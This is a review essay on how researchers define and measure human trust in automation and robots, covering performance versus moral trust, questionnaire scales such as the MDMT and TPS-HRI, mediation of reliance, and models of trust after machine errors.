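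Some of Law and Scheutz's classifications are debatable. They count a person's belief that automation is perfect as a relational factor, though it is a belief about performance. They also treat the choice between a human and a robot worker as relational, citing an experiment in which participants chose the robot for a dangerous job and the human for a menial one. The participants may have been judging which would do the job better, or which they were willing to put at risk.

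Law and Scheutz identify a larger problem, a mismatch between what researchers ask and what they measure. All seven performance papers with a behavioural measure used one that suited the question, but only one of the four relational papers with such a measure did. Ghazali and colleagues (2018), for example, described trust as what people need to feel safe relying on a social robot for physical or even emotional support, but their behavioural measure was whether participants took the robot's advice on what to put in a drink for an alien.

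The exception was an experiment by Behrens and colleagues (2018), who asked participants to tell a robot an embarrassing story and give it their login details for a website. Participants were willing to share more with a robot that had a male voice. Even this measure may not reflect relational trust alone, because someone who doubts the robot's security might withhold a password without suspecting its motives.

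Supervisory control has a similar difficulty. The standard behavioural measures in the pasteuriser tradition are takeovers and delegation, which Law and Scheutz consider suitable mainly for measuring performance-based trust. An operator may switch to manual because the controller seems incompetent or because it seems dishonest, and the computer records the same event either way. Law and Scheutz recommend economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates risks exploitation by a selfish partner, but none of the 33 papers used one.

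### Capability, predictability and integrity

Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, offer a model that keeps the performance bases and adds a moral one. They start from the observation that people already decide whether to trust AI, whatever theorists think of the idea, and that trust is a heuristic for deciding without full knowledge. Their functionalist approach concerns the role trust plays in such decisions and does not depend on what the trusted object is like inside.

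*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to teams of people and robots and phrases its three parts as questions about a teammate.

- **Capability:** is it the most appropriate teammate for this task in this situation?
- **Predictability:** does it act in a way that fits the team's goals, the set principles and the situation?
- **Integrity:** does it act to support the team and the set principles?

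Predictability here involves behavior that is easy to foresee and fits the team's goals. A rover that always abandons its partner at the first obstacle behaves foreseeably, but not in a way that fits those goals.

Hunt and colleagues want robots as well as people to be able to estimate trust, so they tie each part to things that a team can log or infer. Capability depends on what the task is and who is pursuing which goal. Predictability depends on capability together with where and when the action takes place. Integrity depends on predictability together with why the agent acts. In symbols,

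capability = *f*(what, who)

predictability = *g*(capability, where, when)

integrity = *h*(predictability, why)

Because each function feeds into the next, a change in capability can change the estimate of integrity. If a rover fails to reach a casualty because its wheel has jammed, its estimated integrity might also fall, depending on how researchers specify *h*. Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, allowed ability and integrity to vary independently.

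Under the model, teammates also judge integrity one action at a time. In an example from Hunt and colleagues, an agent takes an action that benefits only itself. Teammates might judge this neutrally if nobody else is affected, but badly if the agent could have helped a teammate instead. Over time, these judgements form the agent's reputation. Judging a robot this way requires information about what it did, what else it could have done and which rules applied, but no theory about its mind. Hunt and colleagues expect people, not robots, to settle questions of value. A robot might follow a goal (to defuse a bomb) and a codified principle (to do so without loss of life), but people must decide whether to accept a death to save many others.

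Webb and Hunt adopted the same three parts in 2026 for teams working in dangerous places. They take integrity to cover the moral side of trust in Malle and Ullman's account. In their framework, a team estimates trust throughout a mission and acts when trust falls below the level the next task requires. A robot that must choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian should hand the decision to a person.

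Webb and Hunt's measurements cover only part of their model. They link the team's accuracy, the speed of its decisions and the frequency of human intervention to capability and predictability, but not to integrity. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 22 people each searched a room of about 200 square metres with two rovers, while the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. Participants reported their trust on Schaefer's questionnaire before and after the mission, and changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the rover they used most. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help and said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The participant might have meant that the robot had malfunctioned or that it had abandoned them, and researchers could not distinguish the two from the movement data or a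 single overall trust score.

### The wider theory and the narrow tasks

Defenders of the human-factors tradition can answer that its theorists never confined trust to performance. Lee and See base their account partly on the observation that people respond to technology socially, and their scheme includes process and purpose alongside performance. If a maker designed a controller to conceal faults, an operator could count that against its purpose even if the controller performed well. Muir's grid also included decency and duty to others.

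The reply works for the theory but not for the experiments. Even Jieun Lee's questions about responsibility did not cover duty to others. Lee and See's scheme also matches integrity with process, which leaves a gap. An operator may understand exactly how an algorithm works and still object to its principles, such as a rule that saves the owner money at the expense of the operator's safety.

A defender might add that the machine in plant-control tasks could not be dishonest. The simulated pump had no aims and made no promises. Its display sometimes gave false readings, but operators had little reason to see these as lies. It is therefore sensible to leave honesty out of an account of trust in such a device. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* accepts that only some dimensions of trust may be relevant to a given application.

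This defence limits how far the results apply, because experiments with a pump that cannot betray its operator are poor evidence about trust in a machine that chooses between goals or describes its own work in words. Webb and Hunt's robot with the target building and the civilian makes a choice that did not arise in the pasteuriser experiments. Those experiments do not show whether people would judge that choice by its success rate alone.

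### Trust and mere reliance

Some philosophers object to the idea of moral trust in machines. They draw on Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment, which people feel when something fails to do what they expected, and betrayal, which only a trusted agent can commit. A broken lift disappoints the people who use it, but they would not normally accuse it of betraying them. These philosophers use "reliance" for the attitude of counting on something in this weaker sense, while human-factors researchers use it for the act of leaving the machine in charge.

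Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on current AI but cannot properly trust it. On all three accounts of trust that Ryan considers, if *A* trusts *B* to do *X*, then *A* is confident that *B* will do it, believes *B* is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what *B* does. The accounts differ about what else trust requires.

- On the rational account, nothing more is required, and trust is a prediction.
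- On the affective account, *B* must act out of goodwill towards *A* and be moved by *A*'s trust.
- On the normative account, *B* must have a commitment to *A* and bear responsibility for breaking it.

Ryan holds that AI can meet the rational account but neither of the others, because it feels nothing and cannot bear moral responsibility. He then argues that the rational account describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist boss who behaves decently to the women on his staff only because he fears the law. The women can predict his conduct and so can rely on him, but they don't trust him. Ryan also worries that, in practice, calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

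In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt from sociology. Trust between people involves commitments on both sides, the possibility of betrayal, submission to the other's judgement and the right to make claims on the other. They find none of these between people and robots. They follow the philosopher Lars Hertzberg in distinguishing reliance, in which one remains the judge of the other person's actions, from trust, in which one gives up that position. A control room supervisor is almost by definition a judge in this sense. Wacquez and colleagues suggest that a sociologist could accuse robot researchers of making a category error by studying something other than trust under that name.

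The objection also applies to the performance view as an account of trust, because Lee and See's definition does not mention goodwill. By Ryan's standard, experimenters who use that definition have been studying reliance rather than trust. Philosophers disagree about that standard, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists the relation between trust and reliance among the points on which theories differ.

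It also does not refute the critics' psychological claim. Ryan's argument concerns what machines can deserve, whereas experimenters study what people feel and do. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan discusses, describes "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to people as social others. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, but misplaced trust may still lead an operator to leave the machine in charge. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al also opposes applying trust to AI, but acknowledges the counterargument that this position denies attitudes some people actually have. Wacquez and colleagues report that people often hold robots to norms and can react to a robot's breach much as they would to a person's, even though the robot had no intentions.

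Other philosophers deny that trustworthiness requires feelings. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, propose that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. They use this to explain why people ask such systems to be safe, just and explainable as well as accurate. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, also defend the notion of trustworthy AI, but accept that an account of trust as mere prediction can hardly separate trustworthy systems from reliable ones. On a view like Simion and Kelp's, a controller whose function includes reporting spoiled batches would be less trustworthy if it hid them, whether or not it wished anyone harm.

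Prahl (2025), in *Mortal vs. Machine*, designs a scale for comparing trust in people and robots that measures ability and value congruence but leaves out benevolence. It omits benevolence because current robots cannot have genuine goodwill and because existing questions about it make many respondents drop out. Respondents may drop out because they find it senseless to ask about a robot's kindness, or because the questions are badly worded. Value congruence is how far the robot's priorities match the person's own. For example, an operator may find that a controller heats milk very well but accepts a higher risk of undercooked batches to save steam. She can object to that trade-off without believing that the controller wishes her ill.

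Users can also place moral trust in the people behind the machine. Ryan allows that users can trust the developers and companies responsible for an AI system, though they can only rely on the system itself. Wacquez and colleagues observe that research on social robots almost entirely neglects this trust in institutions, although institutions design and deploy the robots. Webb and Hunt, however, expect members of a hastily formed team to judge an unfamiliar robot partly by their past dealings with the fire service or military branch that supplied it. An experimenter could study this basis of trust even with a pump controller, by giving every participant the same performance record and changing only what they learn about its maker.

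## What trust scores measure and whether they predict reliance

Questionnaires on trust in machines range from a single question to dozens, and they differ in how much they cover besides performance. So whether trust appears to fall depends partly on the questionnaire. Suppose an experimenter tells half the operators of a pump that its maker has hidden faults in the past. The two groups may give the same answers about how often the pump works properly but different answers about deception.

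### What the questionnaires ask

The simplest measure is a single rating. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, distinguish "Do you feel you can trust X?", which may capture a general feeling, from "Do you trust X to do Y?", which works only if the researcher can specify Y. An operator might trust a machine to heat milk but not to report a spoiled batch. A single rating takes seconds but doesn't show why someone trusts the machine. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) recommends a short measure for experiments outside the laboratory, where a long questionnaire may be impractical.

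Jian, Bisantz and Drury's 2000 trust scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, for example that the system is reliable, is dependable or has integrity. The other five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive or underhanded. The researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and adds up all 12. This scoring treats distrust as simply low trust.

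Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, tested that assumption on 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets. The answers fell into two related groups, trust and distrust, as they had in an earlier study of 60 students. In one of the Army studies, the trust items correlated with the agent's perceived reliability in all four trials, but the distrust items did so only in the first. Critics of the performance view would expect this if distrust concerns deception more than errors. However, that study had only 20 participants, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.44 to reach significance, and the study could easily have missed a moderate link between distrust and perceived reliability.

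Researchers often shorten the scale. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) averages ratings of four positive statements adapted from it: that the robot system is reliable, that it is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms, that the person can trust it, and that the person has confidence in it. This version drops the statements about deception, so someone who suspects a reliable robot of lying can show it only by rating the remaining statements lower.

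Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (TPS-HRI) measures trust in robots specifically. Schaefer cut the scale from 156 items to 40, according to *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024). People answer each item with a percentage from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of the time the robot will function successfully. A short version has 14 items, including "predictable", "follow directions" and "perform exactly as instructed".

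The Reliance Intention Scale measures a later step in the sequence from belief to action: how willing a person would be to depend on the robot. This is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See's definition separates trust from reliance intentions, but some researchers treat them as the same thing. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, for example, reports results for "trust (i.e., reliance intentions)".

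Malle and Ullman developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) to cover moral trust as well as performance trust. They began with 62 words and phrases from the literature and a thesaurus, and asked people whether each was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four. For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into two to six unlabelled groups and then named the groups. The most common names were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring", so Malle and Ullman added benevolence as a fifth part. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the items of the second version, which appear below beside those of the first.

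| Part | Version 1, 16 items | Version 2, 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Capable (later Competent) | Capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Ethical | Ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
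| Sincere (later Transparent) | Sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Benevolent | None | Benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The first two parts measure performance trust and the others measure moral trust. Researchers can leave out parts that don't suit the machine. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance parts may be enough for studying a self-driving car, while studying a robot that talks may require the moral parts too. That advice assumes that people have no moral expectations of the car, which is one of the points the critics dispute.

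### How the choice of items changes the score

Suppose people rate a robot 6 out of 7 on the eight performance items of the MDMT's first version and 2 on the eight moral items. The robot scores 6 on a scale with only the performance items and (8 × 6 + 8 × 2)/16 = 4 on the full scale. On the second version, which has twelve moral items, the same ratings give (8 × 6 + 12 × 2)/20 = 3.6. A researcher could report any of these numbers as the robot's trust score, though people's opinion of the robot is the same in each case.

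The same arithmetic affects experiments on disobedience. If a robot refuses a dangerous order, people may lower their ratings for "follow directions" and "perform exactly as instructed" from 100% to 0%. On the 14-item TPS-HRI, the average then falls by 200/14, or about 14 points, even if every other answer stays the same. Part of the apparent loss of trust therefore just reflects the fact that the robot refused. This is easier to notice when researchers use several scales, as they did in one experiment on refusal.

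Predictability is part of the total in a similar way. If people lower their rating of a robot on "predictable" from 6 to 2 and change no other rating, its score on the Reliable part of the MDMT falls by one point. An experimenter who makes a robot less predictable and finds that this score falls has not yet shown that people trust the robot less in any other respect. Reporting the score without the "predictable" item would show whether the other ratings fell too.

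A trust scale can have high internal consistency even when its items measure several related things. Researchers usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 items from the TPS-HRI had an alpha of 0.89. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is approximately *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so 12 items reach 0.89 with an average correlation of only about 0.4.

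Different scales also don't necessarily measure the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024), Yamani, Long and colleagues compared the Jian scale with one by Chancey and colleagues and concluded that they measure distinct constructs. Two measures can also rank partners differently. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a human partner got a higher trust rating than a robot during the task (3.66 against 3.30) but a lower score on the MDMT (3.31 against 3.87). People also relied on the robot slightly more. With 33 or 34 people in each group, chance could account for any one of these gaps.

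It is also hard to say what counts as a high score. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) studied the Human-Computer Trust Scale, whose nine items cover competence, benevolence, perceived risk and the legal, contractual or physical safeguards around a system. After watching a video about facial recognition, 938 people completed the scale and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from complete distrust to complete trust. After the researchers merged neighbouring descriptions, the scores reliably separated only four levels of trust. Beltrão and colleagues suggest that people at the top level may overtrust the system, but a score alone cannot establish this because overtrust also depends on what the system can do.

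### The "does not fit" option

Some people find it odd to rate a pump or a simple robot as "principled". If the questionnaire requires an answer, they may choose 0 because the robot has no principles, or the midpoint because they have no opinion. The researcher cannot tell that 0 from a 0 given by someone who thinks the robot behaved badly.

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) gave people the Reliance Intention Scale, the TPS-HRI and the MDMT, and let them mark any item as not applicable to robots in general or to the particular robot. Many did so for items such as "principled" after reading about a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation. How often people gave these answers changed when the scenario was a game with a humanoid robot, even for items that people had said did not apply to robots in general. Having the option changed overall scores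 little, but it changed how they were interpreted. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommended that researchers offer the option and report how often people use it, so that readers can tell a low opinion of a robot from a refusal to judge it in those terms.

The MDMT lets people answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, and Malle and Ullman report that people do this more for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. Researchers normally treat the answer as missing. In the earlier example, a person who rates the robot 6 on performance and marks all eight moral items "Does Not Fit" gives it an overall score of 6. If the person rates the moral items 2 instead, the overall score is 4. The overall scores of a simple robot and a talking one may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

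These answers are also evidence about the bases of trust. If nearly everyone marked the moral items as not fitting a pump, this would support the view that only performance matters for trust in that pump. A researcher who leaves out the moral items cannot collect this evidence.

### A test with 759 people

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) tested whether each part of the MDMT responds to its own kind of evidence. They recruited 798 adults online and excluded 39 for low-quality answers, leaving 759. Each person read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an aeroplane and rated it from 0 to 7 on the 16 items of the MDMT's first version. Each person then read that the robot's behaviour had changed and rated it again.

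The four settings, four kinds of evidence and two directions of change made 32 conditions, with about 25 people in each. In the airport setting, the robot was a security officer that selected suspicious travellers for pat-downs. The last column below gives the share of the variation in ratings that each change explained. It is given as a range because the share differed across parts of the scale.

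| Kind of evidence | At first | Change for the better | Change for the worse | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes its task 7 times out of 10 | 10 times out of 10 | 4 times out of 10 | 6% to 24% |
| Capable | Selects travellers | Does so by itself | Does so only when a supervisor prompts it | 0% to 3% |
| Ethical | Complies with most of the airport's procedures | Complies with all of them | Disregards them | 13% to 23% |
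| Sincere | Selects travellers | Communicates the reason | Does not communicate the real reason | 0% to 3% |

The ratings of reliability and capability rose and fell together, and so did those of ethics and sincerity. A principal components analysis, which looks for groups of items that change together, put all eight performance items in one group, which explained 35.2% of the variation, and all eight moral items in another, which explained 29.4%. This supports the critics' claim that people distinguish moral trust from performance trust, but gives less support to dividing trust further into four parts.

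But changing the robot's success rate also affected the moral ratings, and changing how well it followed procedures affected the performance ratings. The wording may partly explain this. A security robot that ignores the airport's procedures is arguably doing its job badly as well as acting unethically, and readers might also have taken its behaviour for a malfunction.

The changes in capability and sincerity had little of their intended effect. A robot that needs a prompt from a supervisor may seem to lack initiative, or to be sensibly limited, more than to lack skill. The sincerity result is harder to explain, because a robot that hides its real reason for searching someone seems insincere. Perhaps readers thought security officers had good grounds for not explaining their choices. Whatever the reason, the experiment provides little evidence about how much dishonesty reduces trust.

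The same data give some support to the performance view. Across all kinds of evidence, whether the robot's behaviour improved or worsened explained 43% of the variation in reliability ratings and 39% in capability ratings, but only 17% in ratings of each of the two moral parts. However, these figures depend on how strong the experimenters made each change, as do the pooled effects in research on robots.

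Later results differ on how finely people distinguish the parts. Malle and Ullman report that in the final study of Ullman's 2021 dissertation, scores on all five parts of the second version changed differently depending on the information people received. Ratings of benevolence, for example, changed more after information about kindness than about reliability. But they acknowledge that scores on the parts often correlate above 0.5 and usually form only two groups. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell significantly after a robot violated participants' trust (*p* = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (*p* = 0.07). Only 14 people remained in that analysis, and the two *p*-values do not show that one kind of trust fell more than the other.

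Another weakness is that participants in the 2019 experiment only read about the robot. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* objects that a scale tested this way may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, an expert review of how researchers documented the scale, gives the first version 8 of 13 ticks and the second only 3, partly because many of the second version's details are in the dissertation. Neither version gets the tick for a reported test of validity, meaning a test of whether the scale measures what its designers intended.

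### The claim that trust links reliability to reliance

Even a good measure of trust may predict behavior poorly. Sheridan argued in 1975, and again with Hennessy in 1984, that trust may mediate relationships between people and automation as it does relationships between people. In the usual form of this claim, people trust a more reliable machine more, and that trust makes them rely on it more. Lee and See expect trust to matter most when automation is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for the operator to understand it fully.

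Researchers can test the claim with two equations:

trust = *i*₁ + *a* × reliability

reliance = *i*₂ + *b* × trust + *c* × reliability

Here *a* is the effect of reliability on trust, *b* is the link between trust and reliance among people facing the same reliability, and *c* is the effect of reliability that does not pass through trust. The constants *i*₁ and *i*₂ are starting levels. The part of the effect that passes through trust is *a* × *b*. Suppose that raising a controller's reliability from 60% to 90% adds 2 points to trust and 16 percentage points to the share of time spent on automatic. If each point of trust is associated with 5 more percentage points on automatic at the same reliability, trust accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 of the 16 points.

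In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) tested whether reliability affects reliance through trust, because earlier experiments had given conflicting answers. Thirty-two people supervised a simulated swarm of drones on a foraging mission. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the researchers varied how reliable its recommendations were. They compared each person's behaviour across levels of reliability and found that trust significantly mediated the effect of reliability on reliance. They concluded that trust helps predict how much people will rely on the swarm and is not just a by-product of the interaction.

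The equations cannot fully establish that trust causes reliance, because experimenters can set a machine's reliability but only measure the trust that results. A tired person, for example, might rely on the swarm more and then report more trust in it to justify having done so. Trust and reliance would then be correlated even though trust had not caused the reliance. An experiment that changed trust without changing the machine's performance would give stronger evidence that trust has its own effect.

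In the swarm experiment, people accepted a larger share of the swarm's good recommendations when it was more reliable, but also a larger share of its bad ones, so more reliance was not always better. The total number of mistakes can still fall. If a swarm makes 100 recommendations and 40 are bad, an operator who catches 75% of the bad ones accepts 10. If only 10 are bad and she catches 40% of them, she accepts 6. But she is now more likely to accept any given bad recommendation, which matters if a single one can cause an accident.

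In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) tested whether the effects of trust depend on its source. Thirty-two people did swarm tasks under different levels of reliability and transparency, meaning how much the interface reveals about the swarm's workings. People with more trust of either kind relied on the swarm more and responded faster. But higher reliability-based trust was associated with fewer correct rejections of bad recommendations, while higher transparency-based trust was associated with more.

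This result casts doubt on using a single trust score to predict how well a team will work. Two operators may both rate the swarm 8 out of 10, one because it has usually been right and the other because she can see how it reaches its recommendations. The first has little to help him notice when the swarm is wrong, while the second may see that a recommendation depends on a faulty sensor. Hussein and colleagues conclude that people who must take part in decisions need transparency, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. Defenders of the performance view can accept this, because transparency may help only by letting an operator predict performance case by case.

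### Whether trust improves on a prediction from performance

Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, observe that most research on trust in automation relates the machine's reliability to how people use it, often without measuring trust. They argue that including trust as an intermediate variable is worthwhile only if it makes predictions of use more accurate. For that to happen, something besides the machine's performance must influence trust. If trust depended only on reliability, researchers could calculate it from reliability, and measuring it would not improve their predictions.

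This argument is a problem for the strictest form of the performance view, because the more completely a machine's performance determines trust, the less useful a separate measure of trust becomes. Lewis and colleagues find it plausible that purpose and process also matter, as Lee and See propose, but note that the evidence has mostly been correlations between questionnaire answers and use.

Trust ratings may help predict reliance because people can form different estimates of the same machine. For example, one operator might see a 90% reliable controller fail twice in the first hour, while another sees no failures until the afternoon. Even if both base their trust entirely on performance, their ratings can help predict who will take over. The 90% setting cannot, because it is the same for both operators. A log of the failures each operator saw might work as well as the ratings, so researchers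 would need to test whether trust still improves the prediction after accounting for that log and the operator's self-confidence.

Lewis and colleagues also describe a harsher criticism, that trust in automation is a "folk model", an everyday explanation that no result could refute. The critics point to the great variety of tasks, failures and behaviours that researchers have studied under the name of trust. If an operator leaves a machine on, a researcher can say she trusted it, and if she leaves it on despite rating her trust in it as low, the researcher can say she was too busy to act on her distrust. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating before the experiment which score should predict which behaviour, and under what workload.

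### How well scores predict behaviour

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research comparing trust with dependence, meaning reliance as behaviour. Across people, the average correlation between the two was quite low. In experiments that varied reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when automation became more reliable.

This does not necessarily contradict the mediation result, which came from comparing each person with themselves. Suppose one operator rates a good controller 9 and a poor one 7, and leaves them on 30% and 20% of the time. A second operator rates them 5 and 3, and leaves them on 80% and 70% of the time. Each operator relies more on the controller they trust more, but the second relies on both controllers more than the first does, despite trusting them less. The second operator may be less confident in their own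 skill, or have more work to do.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no link between trust in automation and its use in a cockpit-like simulation. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes, managing four tasks at once, any of which they could hand to automation. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators reported their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and completed the Jian scale after each one. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to use it, or whether they followed prompts to use it.

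The type of task and the workload mattered more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, but system monitoring in only 24 of 68. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. However, the automation's reliability made no significant difference to its use either, so the experiment could not show whether reliability affects use through trust. The trials were short and aviators had three other tasks to watch, so they may not have noticed the difference between 70% and 90% reliability. Using the automation did improve their scores, so they may also have found even the less reliable version worth using.

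A person's general disposition to trust is an even less direct measure. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) examined the 12-item Disposition to Trust Inventory, which people complete before they meet the machine. Its designers made it for online shopping and checked it against people's stated intentions rather than their behaviour. Earlier studies with robots had produced conflicting results on whether it predicts behaviour. Gurney and colleagues used data from three experiments in which a robot gave people recommendations about a series of buildings.

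In two of the three experiments, the inventory did not significantly predict how often people followed the robot. In the third, people who scored one point higher followed it about 5% less often, the opposite of what the inventory's designers would expect. In all three experiments, people's first choice predicted their later ones better than the inventory did. In the third, people who followed the robot's first recommendation went on to follow nearly 12% more of the others. A longer record of early behaviour helped predict later choices in the first experiment, but not reliably in the second.

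These results are evidence against predicting compliance with a particular robot from a person's general disposition. They provide little evidence about trust in that robot, which the inventory does not measure. A person's first choice does not explain her later ones either. She might keep following the robot because she trusts it, dislikes searching for the answer herself, or wants to finish quickly.

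Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note in *More Than Trust* that researchers in a well-known evacuation experiment asked people who had followed a robot whether their decision meant that they trusted it, which may have prompted them to say yes. Weerawardhana and colleagues instead showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply and why. For a fire alarm, 93% said they would follow a robot with a partly human shape and 79% said they would follow a small box on wheels. When the robot asked for identification, 25% said they would comply with the partly human-shaped robot and 38% with the box.

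Some participants mentioned trust, but others mentioned the robot's professional look, its voice, ideas from films or other media, or the situation itself. A person who follows a robot during a fire alarm may simply want to leave the building. Compliance is therefore an uncertain measure of trust, and a questionnaire could correlate weakly with compliance because either one measures trust poorly. The participants in this study also watched a video and only said what they would do, so the percentages may not match what people would do in a real fire.

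## What a fall in trust after a machine's error shows

People usually report less trust in a machine after they see it make an error. Researchers have found this with simulated pumps, decision aids, automated cars and robots, and the performance view predicts it. But the same fall can have several causes. Suppose an operator's trust rating for a controller drops from 80 to 60 after one spoiled batch. She may have sensibly lowered her estimate of how often it succeeds. She may have overreacted, since a controller with a stated reliability of 90% was bound to spoil a batch eventually. Or she may doubt its competence but not its honesty, so that only one basis of her trust has changed.

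### Faults in a simulated pasteuriser

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an early record of how trust changes from trial to trial. Their operators ran a simulated juice pasteuriser with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, the operators completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked well and fell sharply after both faults.

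In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that small faults hardly affected trust, while large ones lowered it more and delayed its recovery. When a fault continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then slowly recovered despite the fault. Operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which is sensible when a pump has failed.

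Lee and Moray summarised the time course in an equation, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give with its coefficients. Slightly simplified, it is

trustₜ = 0.570 trustₜ₋₁ − 0.740 faultₜ + 0.296 faultₜ₋₁ + 0.062 performanceₜ − 0.013 performanceₜ₋₁

Here *t* is the current trial and *t* − 1 is the one before. Performance is output as a percentage of the best possible. The fault variable is 0 for a working pump and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a pump whose flow is wrong by 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. The first term adds 57% of the previous trust rating to the current one, so a loss of trust fades over several trials. The positive coefficient on the previous trial's fault makes trust recover quickly once the fault is gone.

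The table applies the equation to a 35% fault that leaves output unchanged. Each figure is the difference between the ratings predicted with and without the fault.

| Trial | Fault on the first trial only | Fault on every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.96 | −2.96 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −3.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −3.75 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −3.91 |
| 5 | −0.09 | −4.01 |
| 6 | −0.05 | −4.06 |

After a single fault, most of the lost trust returns on the next good trial. If the fault also cuts output by 20 points, the equation lowers trust by a further 1.24 points on that trial and 0.45 on the next. With a continuing fault, trust falls for several trials and has nearly levelled out by the sixth, much as Lee and Moray observed. The equation can account for the later recovery only through a rise in output, which would happen if operators learned to work around the fault.

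The separate fault terms mean that a fault lowers trust even when it doesn't reduce output. Muir and Moray later found that trust also fell after faults that did not harm their plant. This is compatible with operators updating their trust sensibly, since they may reasonably take a harmless fault as a warning of a harmful one.

The equation includes only one previous trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that this was because adding older trials did not improve the fit. Older trials still have some influence through the previous trust rating. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum of these influences, and that it may apply only to the experiment it came from. Raeth and Reising adapted it to combat pilots by adding a measure of danger and a code of 5 for total failure, but their predictions come from simulation,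 not pilots' ratings.

### Trust as a count of successes and failures

Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang's model treats trust as an estimate built up from good and bad experiences. It describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers set the shape of the curve. The first, α, is the weight of the successes so far, and the second, β, is the weight of the failures. The predicted trust rating is the average of the distribution:

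trust = α/(α + β)

The model adds a fixed weight to α after each success and a separate fixed weight to β after each failure. Researchers can fit both weights and the starting values of α and β to each person's ratings. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the dairy operator's forecast earlier, is the special case in which α and β both start at 1 and both weights are 1.

Suppose an operator starts with the equivalent of 8 successes and 2 failures, so her trust is 8/10 = 0.80. If a failure has a weight of 3 and a success has a weight of 1, one failure lowers her trust to 8/13, or about 0.62, and it takes twelve successes to bring it back to 20/25 = 0.80. If the failure also had a weight of 1, her trust would fall only to 8/11, or about 0.73, and four successes would restore it.

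The number of successes needed for full recovery is

*n* = (weight of a failure ÷ weight of a success) × trust/(1 − trust)

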